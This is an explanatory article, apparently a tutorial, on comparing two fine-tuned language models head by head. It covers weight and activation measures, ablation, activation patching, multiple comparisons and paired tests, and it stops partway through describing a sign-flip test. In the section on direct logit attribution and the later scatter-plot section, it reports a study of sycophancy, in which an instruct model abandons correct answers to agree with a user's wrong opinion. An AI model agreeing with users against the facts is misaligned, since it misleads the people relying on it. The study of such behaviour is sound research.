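# Comparing two fine-tuned language models component by component: significance, effect size and multiple comparisons

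## Two models, hundreds of components and the question being asked

Comparing two language models component by component is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A researcher takes two models with a common origin, measures the same quantity at each internal part of both models on the same texts, and lists the parts where the values differ. The result is often a grid with one coloured cell per part. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses green cells where attention to some feature of the text rose with fine-tuning and red cells where it fell. Its clearest pattern is a rise in attention between a document and a query in layers 8 to 22.

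Such grids are hard to interpret because they are so large. A mid-sized model has hundreds of components, and among hundreds of noisy measurements a few will look striking even if nothing relevant has changed.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network). Each of the two computes something from the incoming vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have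 added. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token to another. A head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual-stream vector $x_j$ of each token $j$. For each token $i$, it takes a weighted average of these values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The head computes these weights by matching a "query" vector at token $i$ against a "key" vector at token $j$. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the residual stream. The outputs of all the heads in a layer add up, so a researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. By contrast, an MLP block transforms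 each token's vector separately.

Here, a component is one attention head, one MLP block or one whole layer. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 query heads in each. The heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, seven heads to a set. Bayram's *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts 784 heads in total. *Reviser* (2026), a text-editing paper that uses the model as a reference size, reports a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, 128 dimensions per head and an inner width of 18,944 for each MLP block.

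### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base, usually on a much smaller body of text. In full fine-tuning, training starts from the base weights and may move any of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. The trainer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of the base and learns a small correction to it, so that the fine-tuned model uses

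$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, named by convention and unrelated to models A and B. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 57,344 numbers instead of 12.8 million, less than half of one per cent. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model is identical to the base at the first training step and then diverges from it.

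Studies differ in which matrices receive a correction. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and left the MLP blocks frozen, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports adapters on both. Anyone reading a grid of differences should find out which matrices were adapted. If two fine-tunes carry adapters on attention only, their MLP blocks have the same weights, but the outputs of those blocks will usually differ because the heads have altered the residual stream that reaches them. The per-component difference (the value of the measure in model A minus its value at the same component in model B) therefore does not show, on its own, that training changed that component.

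*DeformAr* (2025), for example, compares BERT models, an older family of transformers, before and after fine-tuning. It reports that the heads' attention patterns shifted a good deal while the weights behind those patterns stayed relatively stable. The contrast is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because the weights were compared by cosine similarity, which stays close to its maximum of 1 whenever a small update is added to a large matrix.

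### Why each head has a counterpart

Head 5 in layer 12 of model A and head 5 in layer 12 of model B began as the same head of the same base model, so we can meaningfully subtract one from the other.

Models trained separately from scratch have no such correspondence between components. Since head outputs are added together, their order within a layer is arbitrary, and head 11 in one training run may do what head 5 did in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies each of small GPT-style models from different random starting weights. To compare two copies, they had to take a head in one and search a whole layer of the other for the head with the most similar attention patterns. Even the best match was sometimes poor. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads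 with the same function can also appear in different layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Across random seeds, these heads appeared at similar points in training, but in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, faced the same problem with 67 models from many laboratories. They computed each head's share of the model's total attention, weighted by the size of the head's output, but had to pool the heads into ten bands of depth to compare models. A model's profile on half of the documents correlated at 0.99 with its profile on the other half, while the correlation between models of different architectures was 0.37. Agreement was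 highest between models where one had been trained from the other. This is consistent with the idea that heads behave similarly before and after fine-tuning, though bands of depth are too coarse to establish this for individual heads.

Better evidence comes from studies of particular tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking, where the model has to recall which object a text has paired with which label. They identified the group of heads that performs this task in the base model Llama-7B, called a "circuit", and then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, the circuit alone reached 97 per cent of the full model's accuracy. In two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without, it reached 89 and 88 per cent. Random groups of heads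 scored close to zero. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for heads that represent the task at hand. In three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the locations of these heads largely overlap between the base and instruction-tuned versions, although the base versions have fewer of them for most tasks.

So the numbering is a good but imperfect guide to which head corresponds to which. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B used components for the task that the base model did not.

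### Four terms from statistics

A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a statistical test is designed to find evidence against, usually that there is no effect. For a coin, it might be that the coin is fair. For a head, it is that the average difference between models A and B is zero over all prompts of the kind being studied, not just the ones the researcher used.

A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The test statistic measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give nine tails. A fair coin gives at least nine heads or at least nine tails in 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is about 0.02.

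This does not mean the coin has a 2 per cent chance of being fair. A coin out of somebody's pocket is almost certainly fair, even after nine tails in ten tosses. The mistake is extremely common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) adds a warning that applies directly to grids of attention heads. The calculation assumes much more than the null hypothesis, including that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. Someone who tosses a hundred fair coins ten times each can expect about two of them to split nine to one or worse,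 so presenting one of those two with its p-value of 0.02 does not show that the coin is unfair.

The *standard deviation* describes how widely individual values scatter around their mean. The *standard error* describes how much the mean would typically change with a new sample of the same size, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose fasting blood sugar has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30 milligrams per decilitre. The standard error is 30 divided by 6, or 5. Individuals typically differ from the mean by about 30, but the population average probably lies within 10 of the measured 106. With 3,600 people, the standard deviation would still be about 30, because a larger sample doesn't make people more alike,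 whereas the standard error would shrink to 0.5.

### Exists, large, explains

Someone who reports that a head "differs" between two models may be claiming any of three things:

- that a difference exists beyond sampling noise;
- that the difference is large;
- that it explains why the two models behave differently.

A researcher compares the average difference with its standard error to test whether a difference exists, and with a standard deviation to measure its size. Adding prompts shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation, so a tiny difference can become statistically significant without getting larger. Suppose a head's true average difference is 0.02 standard deviations. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is too large for the difference to be detected reliably. With 40,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, so the difference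 is four standard errors from zero and the evidence for it is very strong. Two models with different weights will hardly ever have exactly equal averages at any head, so with enough prompts nearly every head becomes "significant", and the length of the list mostly reflects how many prompts the researcher could run.

Sizeable differences can also fail to reach statistical significance. Bayram used a measure of query weight size to compare heads that retrieve facts from earlier in a text with the other heads in the same model. The gap was nearly the same in both models tested, 0.47 standard deviations in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.50 in OLMo-2-7B, but the p-value was 0.43 for LLaMA and 0.0001 for OLMo.

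Explaining behaviour takes evidence beyond p-values and effect sizes, because a head can differ strongly and reliably between two models without affecting the answer. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's output during a run with its output from another run or another model and measures the change in the answer. Prakash and colleagues applied this to Llama-7B, which tracks entities with an accuracy of 0.66, and Goat-7B, which reaches 0.82. They copied only the outputs of the heads that fetch the correct object from Goat-7B into Llama-7B, and Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the level of Goat-7B's.

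### The example of 784 heads

In this invented example, models A and B are two fine-tunes of the same base model. Both have the layout of Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers of 28 attention heads, or 784 heads in total. The models behave differently on a certain kind of prompt, and a researcher wants to know which heads are responsible. She runs 200 prompts of that kind through both models. The measurements are paired because each prompt gives one value from A and one from B at every head. For each head, she averages the 200 differences between A and B, tests the null hypothesis that the true average is zero, and divides the average by the standard deviation of the differences.

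Sixty heads have a p-value below 0.05. The two largest differences, ignoring sign, are 0.30 and 0.22 standard deviations.

With a cut-off of 0.05, a test will flag, on average, 5 per cent of the heads at which nothing differs. If A and B differed at no head, she should still expect 784 times 0.05, or about 39, to be flagged. She has 60, which is 21 more, but she can't tell from the list which 21 might be real differences, and the surplus could itself be luck. Because the models do behave differently, it would be easy to invent a plausible role for every head on the list, including those flagged by chance. Even the head at 0.30 is somewhat suspect, because she noticed it only for being the largest of 784.

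## How a difference at a head or layer is measured

The researcher's findings about her 784 heads depend on which measure she uses, because the common measures can give completely different results for the same head. Descriptive measures record what a component contains or produces while the model runs undisturbed. Causal measures record how changing something inside the model affects the answer. Only causal measures give direct evidence about why A and B behave differently, but descriptive ones take less computation and are easier to apply to every head at once.

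### Weights

The cheapest comparison needs no prompts. Take a weight matrix of a head in model A, subtract the same matrix in model B, and compute the overall size of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

$$d_W = \lVert W^A - W^B \rVert_F.$$

Zero means that the two matrices are identical. The outputs may still differ, because earlier layers may feed the two heads different inputs.

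Weight distance can also overstate the difference between two heads. Doubling every entry of a head's value matrix $W_V$ and halving every entry of its output matrix $W_O$ produces a large weight distance, but the head still adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. Training is unlikely to produce this exact change, but it may well change a matrix in directions that have no effect on the prompts under study, which can't be detected from the weights alone.

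### Activations and attention patterns

To compare activations, the researcher runs both models on the same prompt, records the vector that a component adds to the residual stream at a chosen token, and takes the length of the difference between the two vectors. For attention patterns, she compares the attention weights $A_{ij}$. A difference of zero means that the component has the same output, or the same pattern, in both models on that prompt. Two heads with identical patterns can still produce different outputs, since they may collect different values from the tokens they attend to.

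A distance at layer 15 mixes whatever training did to layer 15 with everything it did to the layers before. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate the two. They run the fine-tuned model and, at each layer $l$, pass the same residual-stream vector $x_l$ through the fine-tuned layer and through the original one:

$$\mathrm{FTC}_l = f^{\mathrm{FT}}(x_l, l) - f^{\mathrm{PT}}(x_l, l),$$

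where $f$ is what the layer adds to the stream. This "fine-tuning component" is zero if the base model's layer would have done the same with that input, even when the plain activation distance is large. The method works on whole layers, but nothing prevents a researcher from doing the same with one head.

A large activation difference may not affect the model's answer, because fine-tuning can change intermediate states considerably without visibly changing the next token, as Nuti and colleagues point out. They therefore also tested the causal effect of the fine-tuning component by rescaling it during the run, but only in all layers together. In Llama 2 13B, increasing the component by 25 per cent raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent.

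Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, had Llama-3.1-70B complete sequences of symbols and identified heads that attend to the odd one out, which seems useful for the task. Removing the 800 heads that best fitted this profile lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50.

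### Direct logit attribution

A model computes the score of a possible next token, its logit, by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector $u_t$ for that token. Since the stream is a sum of contributions, so is the logit. The share of a head that adds the vector $W_O r_i$ at the last token $i$ is

$$u_t \cdot W_O r_i.$$

Models also rescale the stream just before this step, and researchers usually treat the scale as fixed. For a choice between two answers, $u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}$ replaces $u_t$. An attribution of zero means that the head does not directly raise or lower the score. The head may still pass on information that later heads turn into an answer, which the attribution misses. I would call the measure descriptive because it divides up the score from a run without intervening on the model.

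The blind spot mattered in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used four-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly unless the user first states a wrong opinion. They first used the logit lens, which applies the vectors $u_t$ to the running total after each layer, not just the last. All four answers stayed near chance up to layer 16. But when they replaced the residual stream with the one from a run without the opinion, the results showed that the opinion was already influencing the answer from about layer 12. At that depth the model had taken in the user's opinion but had not yet turned it into an answer. A head that carries the opinion at layer 12 could therefore have a direct attribution near zero and still be largely responsible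 for the mistake.

### Ablation

To measure a component's effect by ablation, the researcher replaces its output with something uninformative, reruns the model and records the drop in performance. She does this in models A and B and subtracts one drop from the other. A drop of zero means that the model performed equally well without the component. The component may have contributed nothing on this task, or another component may have performed the same function.

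Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as an uninformative replacement for a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits the output into its average over prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average, zero ablation can damage the model in ways that have little to do with what the head computes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score answers, comes with a similar warning that patching, especially zero ablation, can create activations unlike any that normally occur in the model.

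Mean ablation needs a set of comparable prompts to average over, which is hard to find for open-ended mathematics. When Park and colleagues tried it on a small reasoning model, accuracy fell from about 60 to about 50 per cent whether they removed five supposed reasoning heads or five heads from the base model's circuit. They chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished the two groups. That reason worries me a little, because the groups may not have differed much.

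### Activation patching

Within a single model, activation patching takes two prompts that differ in one respect:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the component's output.
2. Run it on the target prompt and note the answer.
3. Run it on the target prompt again, this time inserting the saved output and letting all later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the answer moved towards that of the source run.

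With $D$ for the logit of the source run's answer minus the logit of the target run's answer, the usual score is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{target}}}.$$

A score of zero means the patch changed nothing, and a score of one means it fully restored the source run's preference. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, combines this score with a count of changed answers. A change counts only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30 per cent of the probability, so that a patch that only disrupts the output isn't counted as a success.

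Chen and colleagues ran the model on two prompts that differ only in whether they include an opinion. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. This changes only the part of the head's output that depends on the opinion, whereas ablation removes the whole output.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Inserting a component's output from a successful run into a failing one tests whether the component is sufficient to repair the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary for the successful run. If two heads carry the same information, corrupting only one may not change the answer, although restoring either would be enough to repair it.

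To compare two models, the researcher computes $R$ for each head in A and in B and takes the difference. Because $R$ is a fraction of each model's own swing between the two prompts, it can differ even when patching a head has the same effect on $D$ in both models. Suppose that patching a head moves $D$ by 0.6 in both models, but the total swing is 6 in A and 3 in B. The head then scores 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, so its effect appears to have doubled. The raw logit changes are therefore worth reporting next to the fractions.

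### Gradient estimates of patching

Patching every head separately is expensive. For 784 heads and 200 prompts, the researcher needs 156,800 patched runs per model. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate from calculus. Write $M(a)$ for the model's score as a function of a component's output $a$, and $\delta$ for the change that the patch would make. The exact effect and its estimate are

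$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the slope of the score at the unpatched output. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the patch.

A straight-line estimate of a patch's effect, based on the slope at the starting point, is often wrong. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways it can be near zero for an important component. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first scores 6 units higher before the weights are computed, which gives it 99.8 per cent of the attention. A patch that puts the second token 6 units ahead moves almost all of the attention, but because the slope at the starting point is nearly flat, the estimate is a shift of about 3 percentage points instead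 of more than 99. The second is cancellation. If a component raises the score by one route and lowers it by another, a small error in either can hide a real effect. *AtP* proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to address saturation, and switching off random parts of the backward pass to address cancellation.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, locate most of the error further downstream. It comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and the curvature at the patched component hardly predicts it (a correlation of 0.04). They propose to compute the leading missing term,

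$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. This takes about three times as long as a plain backward pass. When the term is nearly as large as $\hat\Delta$ itself, the estimate could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, so they recommend screening all heads cheaply and correcting only those.

The errors in gradient estimates vary widely in size. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between estimated and exact effects for connections between components. For the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 and 95 per cent overlap in the top twenty. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 account for 80 per cent of the total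 error. Anyone using gradients should therefore patch at least the top-ranked heads exactly, along with a random sample of the rest.

Comparing two models requires this check on both, because the errors in their estimates may not cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. For example, if fine-tuning sharpened a head's attention, the head's gradient estimate could fall even though its real effect rose.

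### When head 12 of layer 15 is the same head

All of these comparisons rely on the shared base model to match head 12 of layer 15 in A with head 12 of layer 15 in B. Without a shared base, head numbers are arbitrary. Shuffling the heads within every layer of a model, together with their weights, would not change its outputs, but comparing the shuffled model with the original by head number would show spurious differences almost everywhere.

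Sean Trott's study, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, is a good test of what separate training runs do share. He examined nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training. He scored each head by its average attention from a token to the one just before it,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

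on sentences of $n$ tokens from a collection of English stories. In every size of model, heads with a high score emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curve of the highest score over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and to a greater degree. The location of the heads was much less consistent, within one size and especially across sizes.

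Part of this contrast probably comes from the measures. The curve follows the highest score in the model, whichever head has it, and any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also defined the heads by their attention alone, without testing how they affect the model's predictions. Still, the study suggests that it is useful to ask whether two separately pretrained models both contain a head of a certain kind, and when it appeared in each.

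### Patching from one model into the other

With a shared base, the researcher can also patch across models. She keeps the prompt fixed, runs it through A, saves the output of a component, and inserts it at the same place in B. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores and $s_{B \leftarrow A}$ is the score of the patched hybrid, then

$$\frac{s_{B \leftarrow A} - s_B}{s_A - s_B}$$

is the fraction of the gap that the component closes. Zero means that B does no better or worse with A's version than with its own.

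Prakash and colleagues introduced this method under the name cross-model activation patching, and their study of entity tracking remains the best example of it. The models read sentences placing seven objects in seven labelled boxes and had to complete a phrase such as "Box F contains the". The first step was to find the circuit in the base model, Llama-7B. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. For each connection, they inserted activations from a scrambled version of the task and recorded the relative fall in the probability of the correct object. Following the largest falls backwards from the answer gave 90 heads. After dropping those that contributed less than 1 per cent, they had 72, in four groups:

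- Structure Readers collect information about the segment of text in which a box appears.
- Position Detectors work out where in the text the right object stands.
- Position Transmitters carry this position to the last token.
- Value Fetchers attend to that position and retrieve the object.

They then measured faithfulness, which is the accuracy of the model with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, divided by its normal accuracy.

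| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In the arithmetic models, the original circuit's 72 heads alone scored higher than the whole of Llama-7B, so that circuit must have improved. This is only part of the explanation, because a new search in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one. The comparison with random circuits is weaker evidence than it appears. Guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14, so random circuits that score close to zero have probably stopped working altogether.

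To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched the activations of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the Value Fetchers closed the whole performance gap, and patching the Position Transmitters closed a substantial part of it.

I don't think this shows that training improved the Value Fetchers themselves. They come last in the chain, so their output in Goat-7B reflects everything that earlier heads did better. If the answer passes through these heads, inserting their output will carry over the improvement wherever it arose. The gain from the Position Transmitters indicates that at least some of it arose earlier, and Prakash and colleagues suspect several sources. Finding where training made the difference requires a different swap, and *Weight Patching* (2026) proposes moving weights instead of activations from one model to the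 other. It treats components with a large activation effect as likely places where information is gathered and passed on.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the hidden states of one layer at a time between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, then measures the change in the log-probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. This change can't be attributed to the swapped layer alone, because its hidden states also depend on all the earlier layers. A successful patch also doesn't show which part of the vector mattered. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), swapping only 16 directions of the activations at layer 18 was enough for the base model to reach 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance.

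A more basic worry is that nobody trained the hybrid model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with supervised fine-tunes and patches in both directions. In OLMo 2, one of the two model families, the outcome measure was −0.12 for the base model and −0.50 for the fine-tune. Swapping the states at the tokens after the text, at layer 14, moved the base model to −0.59 and the fine-tune to −0.02, so each ended up roughly where the other had been. In the other family, Apertus, a similar patch at layer 12 moved the base model to −0.48, although the fine-tune scored only −0.04, so the hybrid showed an effect that neither original model shows.

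*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this kind of disruption. The experiment tests whether one version of a model can use a carried digit that another version computed. It measures the difference between the effect of a patch from a problem with the opposite carry and the effect of a patch from the other version's run on the same problem. The experiment was exploratory and used 15 pairs of problems. The control is also unsuitable for studying what A does better than B on the same prompt, because it would subtract the difference being studied. In that case, patching in both directions is the better safeguard. An improvement in the receiving model, as in Llama-7B, is also evidence against disruption, which seldom makes a model more accurate.

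### Normalised maps of change

Having scored every head in both models, the researcher still has to decide how to express the change. Park and colleagues looked for heads that "emerge" when models learn to reason about mathematics. They used a refined gradient method that averages the slope over several points between two prompts, which should help with saturation. This gives a score for every connection, and connections below a threshold drop out. A head's importance $I$ is the sum of the absolute scores of its remaining outgoing connections, divided by the total over all heads. The change is

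$$E = \frac{I_{\text{post}} - I_{\text{pre}}}{I_{\text{post}} + I_{\text{pre}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $E$ runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the head's share has stayed the same.

A head whose share of total importance rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gets $E = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. A head that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 gets $0.002/0.004$, which is also 0.5. The two cells have the same colour on a heatmap of $E$, although the first head now accounts for nearly a third of the total and the second for almost nothing. The threshold also inflates small changes. If a head's only connection was just below the threshold before training and just above it afterwards, its importance goes from exactly zero to something small and $E$ jumps to almost 1, so the most vivid cells could easily belong to heads that hardly matter.

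Dividing by the total also means that if one head's importance rises and the others don't change, all the others appear to decline. For example, if all heads together have an importance of 100 units and one head rises from 10 to 60, the total becomes 150. The share of another head that stayed at 10 units then falls from 0.10 to 0.067, so its $E$ is −0.2.

Park and colleagues also used different prompts for the two models. For the base model, the main prompt contained an answer in the base model's style and the contrasting prompt contained one in the reasoning model's style. For the reasoning model, they swapped these roles. The problems were the same, but the difference in text may account for some of the change.

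Park and colleagues tested the emergent heads causally, by zero ablation. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing them reduced the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, or by about one problem out of thirty. On two of the four benchmarks, removing heads found only in the base model's circuit reduced the score more than removing the emergent heads did. In the model with 7 billion parameters, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. They acknowledge that not all emergent heads are important for reasoning.

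### Plotting one model against the other

A scatter plot avoids most of these problems. Each head is a point, with its effect in one model on the horizontal axis and its effect in the other on the vertical axis. Unchanged heads lie on the line y = x, and heads with negligible effects in both models stay near the origin, whatever the ratio between the two effects.

Chen and colleagues used such plots to ask whether instruction tuning creates the heads behind sycophancy. They repeated their patching on Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of the instruct model, and plotted early heads (up to layer 16) and late heads (from layer 17) separately. They measured the early heads by patching between prompts with and without the user's opinion. To measure the late heads, which retrieve the answer, they used prompts with the letters of two answers swapped.

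| | Late heads | Early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope, instruct on base | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Mean effect of the top ten, instruct | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Mean effect of the same heads, base | 0.117 | 0.051 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |

The late heads lie on the identity line. Most of the early heads that carry the opinion already did so in the base model, but their effects are much larger after instruction tuning. The slope of 1.33 probably understates this increase. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so with a correlation of 0.68, the early effects must be spread about twice as widely in the instruct model as in the base ($1.33/0.68 \approx 1.96$).

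The contrast could be inflated because the ten early heads were chosen for having the strongest effects in the instruct model, and heads chosen for a high value in one model tend to have a lower value in the other. The late heads should show some of the same bias, though, and their averages are almost equal. The contrast could also be inflated because each effect is a fraction of its own model's swing, as in the example of 0.1 and 0.2 above. If the opinion moved the base model's logits further, the same push from a head would be a smaller fraction there. The results for the late heads don't rule this out, because their fractions refer to a different pair of prompts. The instruct model also kept its chat format, which the base model lacks. I still think the amplification is probably real, but the factor of two is uncertain.

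A list of the largest changes would probably have been full of early heads, and it would not have shown that the late heads hardly changed, which is what makes the result informative. Such a list can also make one change look like many. Suppose fine-tuning multiplied the effect of every head by 1.33. A head at 0.15 would rise by 0.05 and a head at 0.003 by 0.001, so a top-ten list would contain the strongest heads in order of strength, and a reader might mistake them for ten separate discoveries. On the plot, all the heads would lie on one line. The heads that deserve individual attention are those far from the line.

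When hundreds of heads have effects near zero and a dozen have large effects, those dozen largely determine the plot's slope and correlation. A correlation of 0.96 is therefore good evidence that the heads with large effects kept their roles, but weak evidence about the rest.

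## Testing one component over a sample of prompts

The researcher now has 200 pairs of values for each head. Whether the average difference would persist on new prompts of the same kind depends on how much the difference varies from prompt to prompt and how many of the 200 prompts are independent samples. The number of independent samples can be far lower than 200.

### Why both models should see the same prompts

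A component's effect can vary a lot between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation over prompts was often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

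If the researcher ran A and B on different prompts, all of this variation would end up in the comparison. Suppose that a head's values have the standard deviation $\sigma$ in both models, and that $c$ is the correlation between the two models' values on the same prompt. With $n$ prompts per model, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{(different prompts)}, \qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-c)}{n}\ \text{(same prompts)}.$$

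A head will probably respond strongly to the same prompts in two fine-tunes of one base model, so the correlation $c$ should be high. At $c = 0.9$, running both models on the same prompts makes the standard error 3.2 times smaller. Getting the same standard error with different prompts for each model would take ten times as many.

The prompts should match token for token. If each model generates its own answer, the models process different texts once their answers diverge, so it is safer to run both on one fixed text.

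Testing each model separately and comparing the verdicts is a poor substitute for testing the difference between the models. Suppose a head's effect is 2.5 standard errors above zero in A and 1.5 in B, with equal standard errors. The effect is significant only in A, whatever the value of $c$. But the gap is 0.7 standard errors of the difference if $c = 0$, which is little evidence that they differ, and 2.2 if $c = 0.9$, which is fairly good evidence.

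### The paired t-test

The paired test reduces each prompt to one number, the difference $d_i = a_i - b_i$ between the two models' values. From these differences the researcher computes the mean, the standard deviation and the standard error:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad s_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

The test statistic is the number of standard errors between the mean and zero:

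$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{SE}} = \sqrt n\,\frac{\bar d}{s_d}.$$

Her largest head has a mean difference of 0.30 standard deviations, so $t = 0.30 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 4.2$. If the true average difference were zero, $t$ would follow Student's t distribution with 199 degrees of freedom, which is almost a normal distribution, and a value this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 100,000. For the head at 0.22, $t$ is 3.1 and the p-value is 0.002. Had she used different prompts for the two models, with $c = 0.9$, the largest head would have had a $t$ of only 1.3. (Both p-values still need a correction, since she picked these heads as the largest of 784.)

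The test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. With 200 prompts, the second assumption is usually safe unless a few prompts dominate the average. This can easily happen with the patching score $R$, because it divides by the model's swing between two runs. If a patch moves the logits by 0.2, the score is 0.04 on a prompt with a swing of 5, but 2 on a prompt with a swing of 0.1. Plotting the 200 differences before testing them is quick and shows any outliers. If a handful of tiny swings cause the outliers, she can test the raw logit changes instead.

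### The sign-flip test

A permutation test builds its null distribution by rearranging labels or signs that would be interchangeable if the null hypothesis were true. For paired data, the labels are "A" and "B". If the two models behave alike at a head, it makes no difference which value came from which model, and swapping the two values on a prompt only changes the sign of $d_i$. The algorithm is:

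1. Compute the mean difference $\bar d$ and record its absolute value.
2. Give each of the $n$ differences a random sign, plus or minus, with equal probability.
3. Compute the mean again and record its absolute value.
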